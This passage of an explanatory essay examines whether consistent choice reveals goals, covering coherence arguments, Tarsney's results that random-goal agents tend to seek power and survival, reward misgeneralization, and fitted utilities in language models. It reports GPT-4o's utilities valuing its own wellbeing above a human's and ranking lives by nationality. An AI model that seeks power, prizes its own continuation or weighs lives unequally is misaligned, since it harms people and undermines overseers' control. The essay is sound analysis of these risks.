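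This assumption is less odd than it sounds. Suppose that with probability 0.9 the first step succeeds and leads to a room where pressing button A would bring a second success. Otherwise the first step fails and leads to an identical-looking room where pressing button B would bring a first success. The system should press B, even though it is probably in the room where A works, because a second success would add nothing.

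The observer in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem starts with a ranking of lotteries, but in this theorem the observer starts with behaviour alone and supplies both the belief and the goal. The permissible attributions can therefore differ in much more than the unit and zero point of utility. The observer can describe the toy as afraid of a ruinous wrong turn, or as trying to reach a lamp that it believes is on its left. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework offers no way to rank consistent attributions. They doubt that attributions like the fear of a wrong turn would often be useful, and suspect that a better account of limited memory and reasoning might explain why.

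### The twitching robot

A dispute about advanced AI depends on the same question. Some researchers expect very capable systems to pursue goals forcefully, partly because of a coherence argument. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each improvement. It starts with an apple, swaps it for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for an apple, and has lost three pennies for nothing. A very capable agent would presumably avoid such losses. According to the argument, it would therefore maximize expected utility, and we should expect it to behave as if it had a goal.

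Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues that the last step doesn't follow. Even a robot that lies on the floor and twitches maximizes some utility. As with the father's chess moves, an observer can assign a utility of 1 to whatever movement the robot makes at each point and 0 to any other. The robot doesn't gather resources or resist being switched off, so maximizing expected utility can't by itself imply that a system is dangerous.

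Shah gives a simpler argument for this. In a deterministic world that an AI system could predict perfectly, the system would face no lotteries, so most of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms would not apply. The only remaining requirement would be that the system's ranking of outcomes be transitive. Most people who worry about AI would worry just as much in such a world, so the theorem can't be the source of their worry.

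In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) accepts that an observer can interpret any sequence of actions as coherent. For example, an airline hasn't exploited a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home, because he wanted a trip. But she thinks people have inferred too much from Shah's argument, which shows only that coherence makes no behaviour impossible. Forecasting behaviour depends on which behaviours are likely.

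She also distinguishes between looking coherent and being coherent. Suppose an automated assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The owner now pays $6 for something no better than the $5 membership. An observer could say that the assistant likes agreeing to offers. But if it actually prefers better memberships and more money, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards. It then has a reason to change, if it can detect and correct the problem. Its makers also have a reason to change it, and less wasteful competitors may displace it.

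Grace compares two parked cars to show that the inner difference is real. In one, a couple are happy to sit and talk. In the other, one person wants to go to the mountains and the other to the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are still, but only the second is likely to drive off once the couple in it settle their argument.

Grace expects such changes to lead mostly towards ordinary goals. A system that hasn't settled whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen is more likely to settle on twelve than to come to prefer one peculiar sequence of trades. It will then get more of what it already wanted, because it will stop undoing its own work.

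She doesn't claim that advanced AI must therefore have goals. Nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and people still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. A system with nothing like preferences may have no such internal pressure. A system that always values red balls more highly on Tuesdays wouldn't have any either, because it is consistent. But its owner might want to change it after finding that it had paid $15 for a ball the owner wouldn't have bought for $13.

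Coherence arguments seem best read as descriptions of incentives that affect systems which already have preferences. To apply them to a particular system, we need evidence about its mechanism as well as its behaviour.

### Utilities over lasting states

Other critics of Shah reply that the interesting utilities depend on lasting states of the world, not on whole histories. Suppose an agent's utility depends only on the fruit and money it has at the end of the day, and always rises with money. It would never choose the round of swaps over keeping its apple, because the swaps leave it with the same apple and three pennies fewer.

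As with GARP, this works only if more is better, since any behaviour would maximize the utility of an agent that was indifferent between all states. The description of the state also has to leave out records of the past, such as receipts. Otherwise, the agent's behaviour could be explained by a preference for ending the day with three receipts in its pocket.

Those who defend the coherence argument add that training tends to produce preferences about results. If developers reward a system for what it achieves, training will remove a habit of going round in circles, even though the habit maximizes some utility function over histories. Shah agrees that developers may well build goal-directed systems, and that this is a serious reason for concern. But it depends on facts about training and about what people want to build, which aren't part of the representation theorem.

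Utilities over states also leave out some things that matter to people. An employer may want her staff to win a contract by honest means, even though the signed contract may look the same either way. We therefore can't give the theory content just by forbidding all preferences about histories.

### Gaps in preference

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected to an earlier step in the argument. Writers on AI safety often cite "coherence theorems" as proof that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley examined the theorems these writers cite and found that none of them proves the claim.

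Dominated strategies do not appear in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem or in Savage's. Dutch book arguments concern sets of bets that guarantee a loss, but they restrict only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem, from statistics, links undominated policies to expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Completeness matters because an agent can lack a preference between two things without being indifferent between them. Suppose a woman has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference with the dollar added, she has a gap in her preferences, which the completeness axiom forbids. Making her pick one wouldn't show that she was indifferent, because she might pick either, with or without the dollar.

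A gap can expose her to a loss. Suppose she has the egg and a dollar. She might swap both for the album, since she doesn't prefer them to it, and then swap the album for the egg alone. She would end up a dollar poorer and otherwise no better off.

Her preferences allow these swaps but don't require them. Thornley proposes that she follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she had given up the egg and dollar for the album, she would refuse the egg alone. He argues that this policy protects her from all such losses and never makes her act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which swaps are coming and she can predict her own later choices. In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published coherence arguments for all four axioms, but those for transitivity, independence and continuity assume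 completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with gaps in its preferences.

Shah replied that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. For example, it is easy to prove that if an agent puts a price on every possible switch and no series of switches can bring it back to where it started at a loss, its preferences contain no cycles. He also thought an informal summary of a theorem could reasonably leave out some of its assumptions, and said that critics had already questioned whether an AI system must have preferences at all. Thornley accepted the result about cycles but replied that avoiding them is a much weaker condition than maximizing expected utility. By the end they agreed about the mathematics but still disagreed about how badly others had misdescribed it.

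Thornley is right that avoiding losses doesn't require complete preferences between eggs, albums and dollars. But if we describe outcomes in more detail, a utility function can still fit the woman's behaviour. It only has to rank "the egg alone, after giving up the egg and a dollar" below the album. Her preferences are incomplete, but whether her choices violate the theory depends on which descriptions of outcomes we allow.

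Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, treat completeness as something designers can choose to give up. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better, without letting them reply that they can't compare the two. A person who can't compare them may choose one answer today and the other tomorrow, and a machine that learns from her choices will treat her as irrational. Benavoli and colleagues argue that machines should be able to represent that a person can't compare two options. They also drop the continuity axiom, so that an instruction to shut down can take absolute priority over any task. If designers can build competent systems without these axioms, competence alone doesn't guarantee that a system satisfies them.

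### Penalizing contrived goals

Another way to restore content is to allow every utility function but make contrived ones less probable. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. The system may be a device, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs, or an agent, which chooses outputs that serve a goal, with occasional errors. If the two explanations are equally probable at the outset, Bayes's rule gives

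P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / (P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)).

To calculate P(behaviour | agent), the observer averages the probability of the behaviour under each possible goal, weighted by the goal's prior probability. For devices, the observer averages over possible rules instead.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on an object that moves around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Each candidate goal was to reach a particular balloon. The candidate rules determined the object's next move based on its last move and whatever was in front of it.

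| What the object did | Better explanation | How many times as probable |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | device | over 250 million |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | device | over 30 million |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | agent | about 940 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough | agent | nearly 100,000 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | device | about 12 |

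The result for the blue balloon shows that a system doesn't have to be perfectly efficient to count as an agent. Few simple rules would have led the object through the walls to that balloon, so the goal was still the better explanation. In another run, the object headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The object counted as a device if agents had to keep one goal throughout, but as an agent if they could occasionally change goals.

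The results therefore depend on which candidate goals are listed. The object that turned at walls might have had the goal of avoiding them, but that goal wasn't on the list. If the list had included "do exactly what this object does", with the same prior probability as reaching a balloon, every object could have scored well as an agent.

For a more general list, Orseau and colleagues suggest halving a goal's prior probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. Suppose a rule takes 40 bits to write down, and a utility function that rewards obeying it takes 45, because it has to contain the rule as well. Both predict the same behaviour, so the device explanation is 2⁵, or 32, times as probable. The goal-based explanation is more probable for AlphaGo's policy network, which chooses moves in the board game Go, because describing the network would mostly take a huge list of numbers, while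 the goal of winning at Go is short. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it's cold" and "keep the room near 20 °C" are about equally simple.

This answers the charge of emptiness better than a ban on fine-grained descriptions, since a contrived goal remains possible and only needs more evidence. But the answer depends on how the observer measures simplicity. If only length matters, any agent can also be described as a device that contains a planning program, which adds at most the length of that program. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider a measure that also penalizes computing time. They also assume that agents pursue their goals fairly well, which excludes the perverse planners that made simplicity an inadequate guide in the father's case.

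Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, measure a policy's goal-directedness by comparing two ways of generating policies. The first picks a policy at random. The second picks a reward function at random and then finds a policy that is nearly optimal for it. A policy's goal-directedness is its probability under the second method divided by its probability under the first.

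Suppose a robot lives in two rooms and can stay or move at each step. It has four policies: always stay, always move, go to room A and remain there, or go to room B and remain there. Picking at random gives each a probability of 1/4. If the reward depends only on which room the robot is in, the best policy is to go to the more rewarding room and remain there. Each of the last two policies then has a probability of 1/2 and a score of 2, while always staying and always moving score 0. But if rewards can also depend on the robot's movements, always moving is the best policy for some reward functions, and its score rises above 0. As with the fruit trader, the measure distinguishes between behaviours because we restrict what rewards may depend on.

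Xu and Rivera also use sparse rewards, which are close to zero almost everywhere, because a policy that scores well on them usually has to look several steps ahead. In 10,000 small random environments, they trained a classifier to distinguish policies that were best for some reward from random ones. The most useful feature was how often a policy stayed in the same state. Goal-directed policies did this less, which makes sense if they pass through most states on the way to a rewarding one.

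They then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, on mathematics problems. In some runs the training signal came from every word or word fragment in the text, and in others from only one or ten. A classifier could tell these runs apart from the model's internal activity, even for models trained on a different set of problems. Sparse training therefore leaves a detectable trace, but this is weaker evidence about goals, since the classifier learned only to recognize how developers had trained the model.

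### What it takes to predict power-seeking

Many fears about AI come from the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. The twitching robot maximizes some utility but has no use for power, so the idea needs further support. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) works out what that support must be.

Tarsney models an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of finitely many outcomes. He assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility over these outcomes, though he is sceptical that optimization will inevitably produce such agents. To represent knowing nothing about the agent's goals, he draws its utility function at random. The draw favours no outcome over any other and excludes no range of utility functions, but it has zero probability of making the agent indifferent between all outcomes.

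An agent's power is the range of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about. Suppose there are three outcomes. Going left leads to A for certain, and going right lets the agent choose between B and C. Each outcome has the same chance of being the agent's favourite, so an agent with random goals goes right with probability 2/3. Tarsney proves several general results of this kind:

- If going right makes available every lottery that going left does, and others besides, the agent is more likely to go right. It isn't certain to, because it may have no use for the others.
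- If going right also lets the agent shift some probability from any outcome to any other, starting from any lottery available on the left, it is practically certain to go right. Extra money or computing power might have this effect.
- If the lotteries on the right would include those on the left once we swapped some outcomes for others, the agent is at least as likely to go right as left.

Survival usually fits the first pattern, because a living agent can often get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. An agent may also take risks to gain power. For example, if its present position has an expected utility of 0.4, a more powerful position has 0.9, and failure has 0, it will try for the more powerful position when the chance of failure is below 5/9.

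These results can't be used to rank every pair of situations by power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can go left or right. If it goes left, it can eliminate any one outcome and gets each of the others with probability 1/3. If it goes right, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and gets each of the others with probability 1/6. An agent that assigns utility 0 to one outcome and 1 to the rest should go left, where its expected utility is 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that assigns utility 1 to one outcome and 0 to the rest should go right, where its expected utility is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of random agents, unless we know more about how they get their goals.

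Which results apply also depends on how outcomes are described. If each outcome included the whole history that led to it, going left and going right could never lead to the same outcome, so the first two results would never apply. The third would still apply, but it depends on the draw favouring no outcome in advance. Developers don't choose goals that way, and Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. An agent might also have a strong aversion to seeking power, though he thinks that if we know nothing about its preferences, we should think an attraction to power just as likely.

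His results are most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Nearly every agent that maximizes expected utility over outcomes would find such power attractive, unless it already expected to do very well or stood to lose a lot by seeking it. The results predict much less in a world with many strong rivals, where seeking power is dangerous and means giving up other things.

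## Does consistent choice reveal an inner goal?

Tarsney's results are about agents that maximize expected utility over outcomes. When a real animal or machine chooses as such an agent would, we may suspect that it has an inner objective, meaning a goal represented inside it that helps cause its behaviour. Dietrich and List argued that good theories of choice give us a reason to believe in such inner states, but we can't tell from their argument which systems have them. To find out, we need to know how easily a system without an inner objective could have made the same choices, and what happens inside the system when it chooses.

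### Random shoppers and a hurried chess program

In 1962 the economist Gary Becker showed that shoppers who want nothing in particular can still obey the law of demand, under which people buy less of a good when its price rises. Suppose a shopper has $8 and divides it between apples and bread at random, with every division equally likely. On average she spends $4 on apples, which buys 4 apples at $1 each but only 2 at $2 each.

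*A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer* (Peck, 2006) gives a simple proof that covers any pattern of randomness. If the shopper has income I and spends an average share a of it on apples at price p, she buys aI/p apples on average. Someone who maximized the utility function xᵃy¹⁻ᵃ, where x is the number of apples and y the number of loaves, would buy the same number. The averages therefore pass the revealed-preference test, although nothing in the shopper corresponds to the function.

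A shopper's individual purchases may fail the test, but they usually won't if there are only a few of them. The shopper in the first section, who had $10 a week, failed by spending less than a third of it on whichever good was cheaper in each of two weeks. A shopper choosing at random would do that only one time in nine. So passing the test is weak evidence of a goal unless random choices would probably have failed it.

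According to Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, the economist Israel Kirzner replied that Becker hadn't eliminated rationality, since his consumers take prices as given. This objection is reasonable if the aim is to explain a whole market, including where its prices come from, but it doesn't affect the point about a single shopper. Experimenters now use Becker's shopper as a rival hypothesis. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments of this kind and argues that the "as if" defence is weak and has had a bad influence on how economists design experiments.

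A system can also have an explicit goal and choose inconsistently. A chess program, for example, might have an evaluation function that counts 1 for each pawn, 9 for a queen and so on, and subtracts the opponent's total. The program looks as far ahead as its time allows and picks the move that leads to the best score. In one position its queen can take a pawn. Looking one move ahead, the program scores the capture 1 and a quiet alternative 0. Looking two moves ahead, it finds that the opponent would then take the queen, which makes the capture's score −8.

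Suppose a chess program divides its time equally among the moves it is considering. If it considers only a quiet move and taking a pawn, it has time to find the danger in taking the pawn, and it makes the quiet move. If it also considers a third, obviously bad move, it has less time for each and takes the pawn. No single ranking of the moves fits both choices, unless we count taking the pawn after a short search as a different outcome from taking it after a longer one. Yet the program does have a goal, which is written in its code.

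### A worm with 302 neurons

Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, applied the revealed-preference test to a microscopic worm with 302 neurons. The two goods were species of bacteria, which the researchers called high-quality and medium-quality food because worms grow somewhat faster on the first. A small device held each worm by its middle at the border between two streams of liquid, one carrying each food, and left its head free to swing between them. Worms swallow by contracting their throats, and electrodes counted these contractions for 12 minutes.

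Each contraction takes in about the same volume of liquid, so a worm gets more bacteria per contraction from a denser stream. Katzen and colleagues treated contractions as money and defined a food's price as one divided by its density, so doubling the density halves the price. A worm can't use the same contraction in both streams, just as a shopper can't spend the same dollar twice. Some worms swallowed faster than others, so they used the share of contractions in each food instead of the number.

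The worms obeyed the law of demand. With the same food in both streams, doubling its density roughly quadrupled the amount they ate. Part of this increase is arithmetic, as in Becker's case, since a worm that swallowed at a constant rate would eat twice as much. But the worms also swallowed more often when the food was denser.

For the main test, Katzen and colleagues used seven combinations of food densities. Some of the worms had spent the previous day among patches of both foods, while the rest had known only standard laboratory bacteria. Both groups preferred the high-quality food when the densities were equal, and the preference was stronger in the worms that had experience of it. Both groups also made a larger share of their contractions on the high-quality food as its relative density rose, and made most of them on the other food when the better one was sparse enough. Neither group's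 average choices violated GARP, and neither did any of a hundred million simulated data sets with the same averages and margins of error.

These seven budgets made the test easy to pass. Katzen and colleagues calculated that an animal choosing its shares at random would pass 87 per cent of the time, but only 6 per cent of the time on a set of 11 budgets often used with people. They fitted a curve to the measured shares to predict what worms would choose from the 11 budgets, but didn't test this on worms. The predicted choices contained no violations, and had at least a 98 per cent chance of passing after allowing for measurement error.

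But the researchers also prove that any curve of this shape must pass the consistency test. A worm's choices over two budgets can contradict each other only if it uses a smaller share of its contractions on a food when that food is relatively cheaper. On the fitted curve, the share always rises as the relative price falls. The prediction for the 11 budgets therefore follows from the curve and adds little evidence beyond it.

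Each worm also encountered only one combination of densities, so no individual could contradict itself. The choices that passed the test were averages over groups of 6 to 28 worms, and Becker showed that averages can be consistent when individuals aren't. We can at least rule out worms that divided their contractions evenly at random, because their average share would have been about half at every combination of densities. The experiment is good evidence that worms respond to relative density in an orderly way, but much weaker evidence that any one worm ranks mixtures of food.

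Katzen and colleagues also fitted a utility function that economists often use for human consumers:

U = (βhᵖ + (1 − β)mᵖ)^(1/p)

Here h and m are the amounts of high-quality and medium-quality food, β is the weight on the high-quality food, and p (the paper's ρ) describes how well one food replaces the other. If p is 1, the foods are perfect substitutes and a worm should feed only in the stream that yields more utility. If p is lower, a mixture can be best. The function fitted the averages closely, and β and p were higher for worms that had experience of both foods.

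It is unclear what this function measures. At nearly every combination of densities, a worm that maximized its high-quality food, its total food or its expected growth would have fed in only one stream, but the real worms fed in both. A mixture may be good for them, or they may keep checking the other stream in case it improves. Katzen and colleagues also suggest that a worm may be physically unable to stop its head from swinging across, in which case its apparent preference for variety would partly reflect a limit on how it moves.

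### How the worm steers

Katzen and colleagues propose a mechanism that doesn't require the worm to store a utility function. A worm crawls by swinging its head from side to side, and swings further towards the side where an attractive smell or taste is getting stronger. In the experiment, worms swallowed at about the same rate in both foods, so their preference depended on how long their heads stayed on each side.

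Some of the worm's sensory neurons become active when a food signal arrives, and the model assumes that they lengthen the swing. Others become active when the signal fades. Researchers already knew that artificially activating some of these shortens the swing, and the model assumes that activating the rest does too. If both effects vary steadily with the relative density of the foods, a worm will spend more of its time in a food as its relative price falls. Its choices will then pass the revealed-preference test, although each swing depends only on what the worm senses at that moment. Katzen and colleagues haven't yet tested the full model.

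Katzen and colleagues looked for a signal of utility in a pair of sensory neurons called AWC, which help guide worms to food. AWC became active when food disappeared, and also when better food gave way to worse, even if the foods alternated every two seconds. But across the seven combinations of densities, its activity did not correlate with the fitted utility of what the worms ate, their preference for the high-quality food, or any of more than a dozen other economic quantities. AWC was most active when the two densities were about equal, so that density did not indicate which food was better. The researchers suggest that AWC signals changes in relative quality.

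The worm could still represent utility elsewhere, since it has 12 pairs of sensory neurons that respond to food. But a simple steering rule would explain its choices, and no known quantity inside the worm matches the fitted utility.

A reviewer of Katzen and colleagues' draft suggested an even simpler explanation: worms follow the concentration of a single odour. The two foods would then be weaker and stronger doses of the same good. In the published paper, Katzen and colleagues reply with a test of familiarity. Worms swallowed the food they grew up on at the same rate whichever of the two it was, but they swallowed unfamiliar food more slowly. If the foods differed only in the strength of one odour, the equal rates would mean that the odour was equally strong in both, so neither food could seem unfamiliar. This is reasonable evidence that worms can tell the foods apart, but they could do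 so without a common scale of value.

### Monkeys and juice

Monkeys provide a better case for an inner quantity. Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, measured the utility of blackcurrant juice for two monkeys with a version of the method from the first section. They kept the gamble's probability at one half and varied the sure amount until the monkey was indifferent between the two. On one day, a monkey was indifferent between 0.76 ml for certain and an even chance of 0.1 ml or 1.2 ml. If 0.1 ml has utility 0 and 1.2 ml has utility 1, then 0.76 ml has utility 0.5. The sure amount that the monkey finds as good as an even chance of 0.76 ml or 1.2 ml then has utility 0.75, and other utilities can be found the same way.

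The resulting curve was steepest in the middle. The monkeys sought risk when the amounts of juice were small and avoided it when they were large. The curve also predicted the sure amounts that the monkeys treated as equal in value to 12 new gambles, and its predictions were more accurate than those based only on the average amount of juice.

Stauffer and colleagues then recorded 83 dopamine neurons, which respond when a reward is better than expected, in a task where the monkeys made no choices. A cue signalled one of three gambles, each with equal chances of two prizes: 0.1 or 0.4 ml, 0.5 or 0.8 ml, or 0.9 or 1.2 ml. By the study's measure of effect size, the neurons responded about twice as strongly to the larger prize in the middle gamble as to the larger prize in either of the others. Neurons that responded only to volume would have responded equally to all three, because each larger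 prize was 0.15 ml above its gamble's average. The difference matches the utility curve, because 0.15 ml adds the most utility where the curve is steepest.

The researchers also gave the monkeys different amounts of juice at unpredictable moments while recording from another 37 neurons. The neurons' average responses closely followed the curve measured from gambles, with correlations of 0.94 for one monkey and 0.97 for the other.

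This is much stronger evidence than a good fit to choices, because the neural responses could easily have had a different shape. It also helps with the problem of the cautious shopper, whose choices between gambles couldn't reveal how strongly she wanted pasta, because a response to unexpected juice involves no gamble. If that response reflects how strongly the monkey wants the juice, these monkeys are like the shopper who averages her strengths of desire.

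Responses to the smaller, disappointing prizes didn't reliably follow the curve across the recorded neurons, perhaps because these neurons fire so slowly at rest that they can't slow down much. The main measurements also used only even chances, so they provide little evidence about choices like Allais's, which involve very unequal chances.

Recording a neuron doesn't show that its activity causes a choice. Stauffer and colleagues found that a simulated learner trained on the dopamine responses came to value two gambles in the order of their expected utilities. A brain could therefore learn its preferences from this signal, but they accept that their data can't show that utility originates in dopamine neurons. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, a later review, proposes a mechanism by which animals maximize reward, with the signal as its key part.

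### Utilities fitted to language models

Researchers usually measure the preferences of language models by asking them to choose between descriptions. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models using 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". Each question presented two descriptions and required the model to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked the questions with the options in both orders and sampled several answers to estimate how likely a model was to choose one outcome over the other.

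They then assumed that the utility of each outcome x varies randomly around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose the better outcome 84 per cent of the time. A computer finds the means and variances that best fit the answers.

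Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent expected if answers were chosen by coin toss. As models grew, the utility of a lottery also came closer to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, even when the model had to work out the probabilities, as with an election. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

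Some of the utilities were disturbing. Those of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

The consistency is real, but averaging over both orders of the options hides one kind of inconsistency. A model that always answered "A" would choose each outcome half the time, so it would count as indifferent. Its averages would look orderly even though it had ignored the content of the question, much as averages conceal the contradictions of Becker's shoppers. This can't explain the strong preferences of the largest models, which didn't depend much on order, but it matters for close comparisons.

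### Changing the question

The preferences also depend on which answers are available. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in different countries, once on a four-point scale that forced it to favour one side and once on a five-point scale with a neutral answer. The model's answers on the four-point scale produced a ranking of countries, but when it could answer neutrally, it consistently valued the lives equally.

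The forced choice may have created the ranking, as it could for the woman with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Alternatively, the model may have a slight bias and have learned to give the polite answer when it can. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that GPT-4o might deny such preferences if asked directly. The comparison is consistent with both interpretations, but it shows that we can't assume the model would follow the ranking when it is free to treat people equally.

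Other researchers have found that models' judgments change with the order of the options, the wording and the method of asking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reviews this work, including evidence that models used as judges produce cycles when they compare answers in pairs, and proposes that the cycles are a sign that one model has several rankings. If so, the model is like the family that voted on its holidays, and no single utility function describes it well.

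A related problem arises when people use a model to estimate someone else's preferences. If the model estimates that a traveller would pay $200 for one hotel room and $150 for another, it should also estimate that $50 would make up for getting the worse room. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested six models this way on flights, apartments and hotels, and found large, persistent inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. These results concern estimates of a person's preferences, so they don't contradict Mazeika and colleagues' results about the models' own choices. But they show that a model can be consistent on one type of question without being consistent on another.

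### From preferences to action

If a fitted utility measures something a model wants, we would expect it to affect more than the model's answers to questions about preferences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices about policies and about saving people of different nationalities and religions, and animals of different species. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting.

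The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each piece was an entry in a competition, and the models were told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Each model did the same task twice, once for an outcome it had ranked highly and once for an outcome it had ranked low. Three other language models compared the two entries without knowing which was which.

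| What differed between the two prompts | How often the entry from the first prompt won, excluding ties |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome, against a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference, since the margin of error for 51.2 per cent includes 50. The other rows show that the models could do better work, because they did when the prompt urged them to. The sponsor's promise also had some effect, because the models' work got worse when the promised outcome was harmful. Zhou and Ackerman had chosen harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid.

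This undermines the inference from consistent choices to a goal that the model will work for, though it doesn't prove that the models lack preferences. A conscientious translator may care which charity benefits and still do her best for either. On the choice-summary view, the utilities still accurately summarize the choices that Zhou and Ackerman recorded. But someone who thinks utility measures desire has to explain why the desire had no effect on the work.

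Some other experiments did find effects on behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how persistently models work on a task leading to a donation depends on who will receive the money. Zhou and Ackerman also describe a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their refusals and advice about donations, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. This may be because advising, refusing and persisting are all choices, which makes them more similar than task performance to the questions researchers used to infer the preferences.

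In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models tended to prefer technical jobs to real estate, explaining concepts to giving relationship advice, and well-written prompts to badly written ones. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. These choices are better evidence than answers to hypothetical questions, because they determined what the model did next.

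Choices in one setting may still be a poor guide to choices in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the preferences that models showed in standard questionnaires with those inferred from their moves in strategic games. Every model gave the environment a lot of weight in the questionnaires but much less in the games, where the models also gave less weight to their partner's payoff.

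### Why a trained system need not want its reward

Developers choose the reward used to train a system, but that choice does not by itself settle what the system wants. After the system acts, the training program uses the reward to adjust numbers inside the system so that actions that led to higher reward become more likely. The system may never receive the reward as an input. Once training is over, developers can stop calculating the reward, and the system will act as it did before.

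Training favours any mechanism that earns a high reward in the situations the system encounters. Suppose developers train a hospital delivery robot in a building where a blue line on the floor always leads to the ward, and reward it for each delivery. A robot that aims for the ward and a robot that follows blue lines earn the same reward, so the rewards alone can't determine which one training produces. If the developers then move the robot to a building where the blue line leads to the canteen, the first will look for the ward and the second will follow the line to the canteen.

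The blue-line robot is perfectly consistent, and an observer could describe it as maximizing a utility function, but it may not represent deliveries at all. Similarly, an animal can care about food without caring about its number of offspring. A system could instead come to represent its reward and pursue it. That system would also do well in training, so we would need evidence from inside it to know whether it was pursuing reward.

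Developers often train language models with a reward model, a separate program that predicts which answers people will prefer. Mazeika and colleagues warn against confusing its scores with the language model's own values. They also found that larger models have more similar utilities, and suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text. Wang and colleagues report that training objectives don't explain many of the preferences they found, including one for leisure. If that is right, we can't learn what a model prefers from its reward function alone.

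Interpretability researchers look for such preferences in a model's internal activity. One tool is a linear probe, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of the activity at some point in the network. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict the utility of each outcome. In larger models, the probes accounted for the model's choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This shows that the activity contains information about the utilities, but not that the model uses it. A model trained on a large amount of text probably represents how desirable people find most things, and a probe could detect this representation even if it had no effect on the model's choices.

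Researchers can test whether internal activity affects choices by changing the activity and seeing whether the choices change. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports such a test on two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. The researchers first trained a probe on the models' choices between tasks. Then, while a model was reading about a task, they added activity in the direction the probe had found. This had a large effect on which task the model went on to complete.

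That is the strongest evidence so far that a utility fitted to a language model's choices can correspond to something that helps cause them. Nobody has shown this for the worm. The one pair of neurons that Katzen and colleagues examined didn't even correlate with utility. But the probe was trained to predict the language model's choices, not the reward used to train the model, so it doesn't show whether those choices agree with that reward.

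The preferences may also belong to a persona, the character the model is playing, such as a helpful assistant. Someone who fitted a utility function to an actor's choices on stage would learn what the character wanted, and might find activity in the actor's brain that caused those choices. They would still have to watch the actor in other roles, and at home, to learn which preferences were the actor's own.

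## Whose interests the utility serves

Even if we learned which preferences were the actor's own, they might not be for her own good. She may take roles she hates because they pay for her brother's operation. A utility function that describes her choices perfectly may then assign the highest utility to the role that leaves her worst off.

### Egoists, altruists and trustees

Sen argued in *Rational Fools* (1977) that a definition hides this possibility. If economists define preference by choice and call the resulting number the person's own utility, then everyone who chooses consistently maximizes their own utility, whether they are an egoist, an altruist or a class-conscious militant. Sen called this an "enchanted world of definitions".

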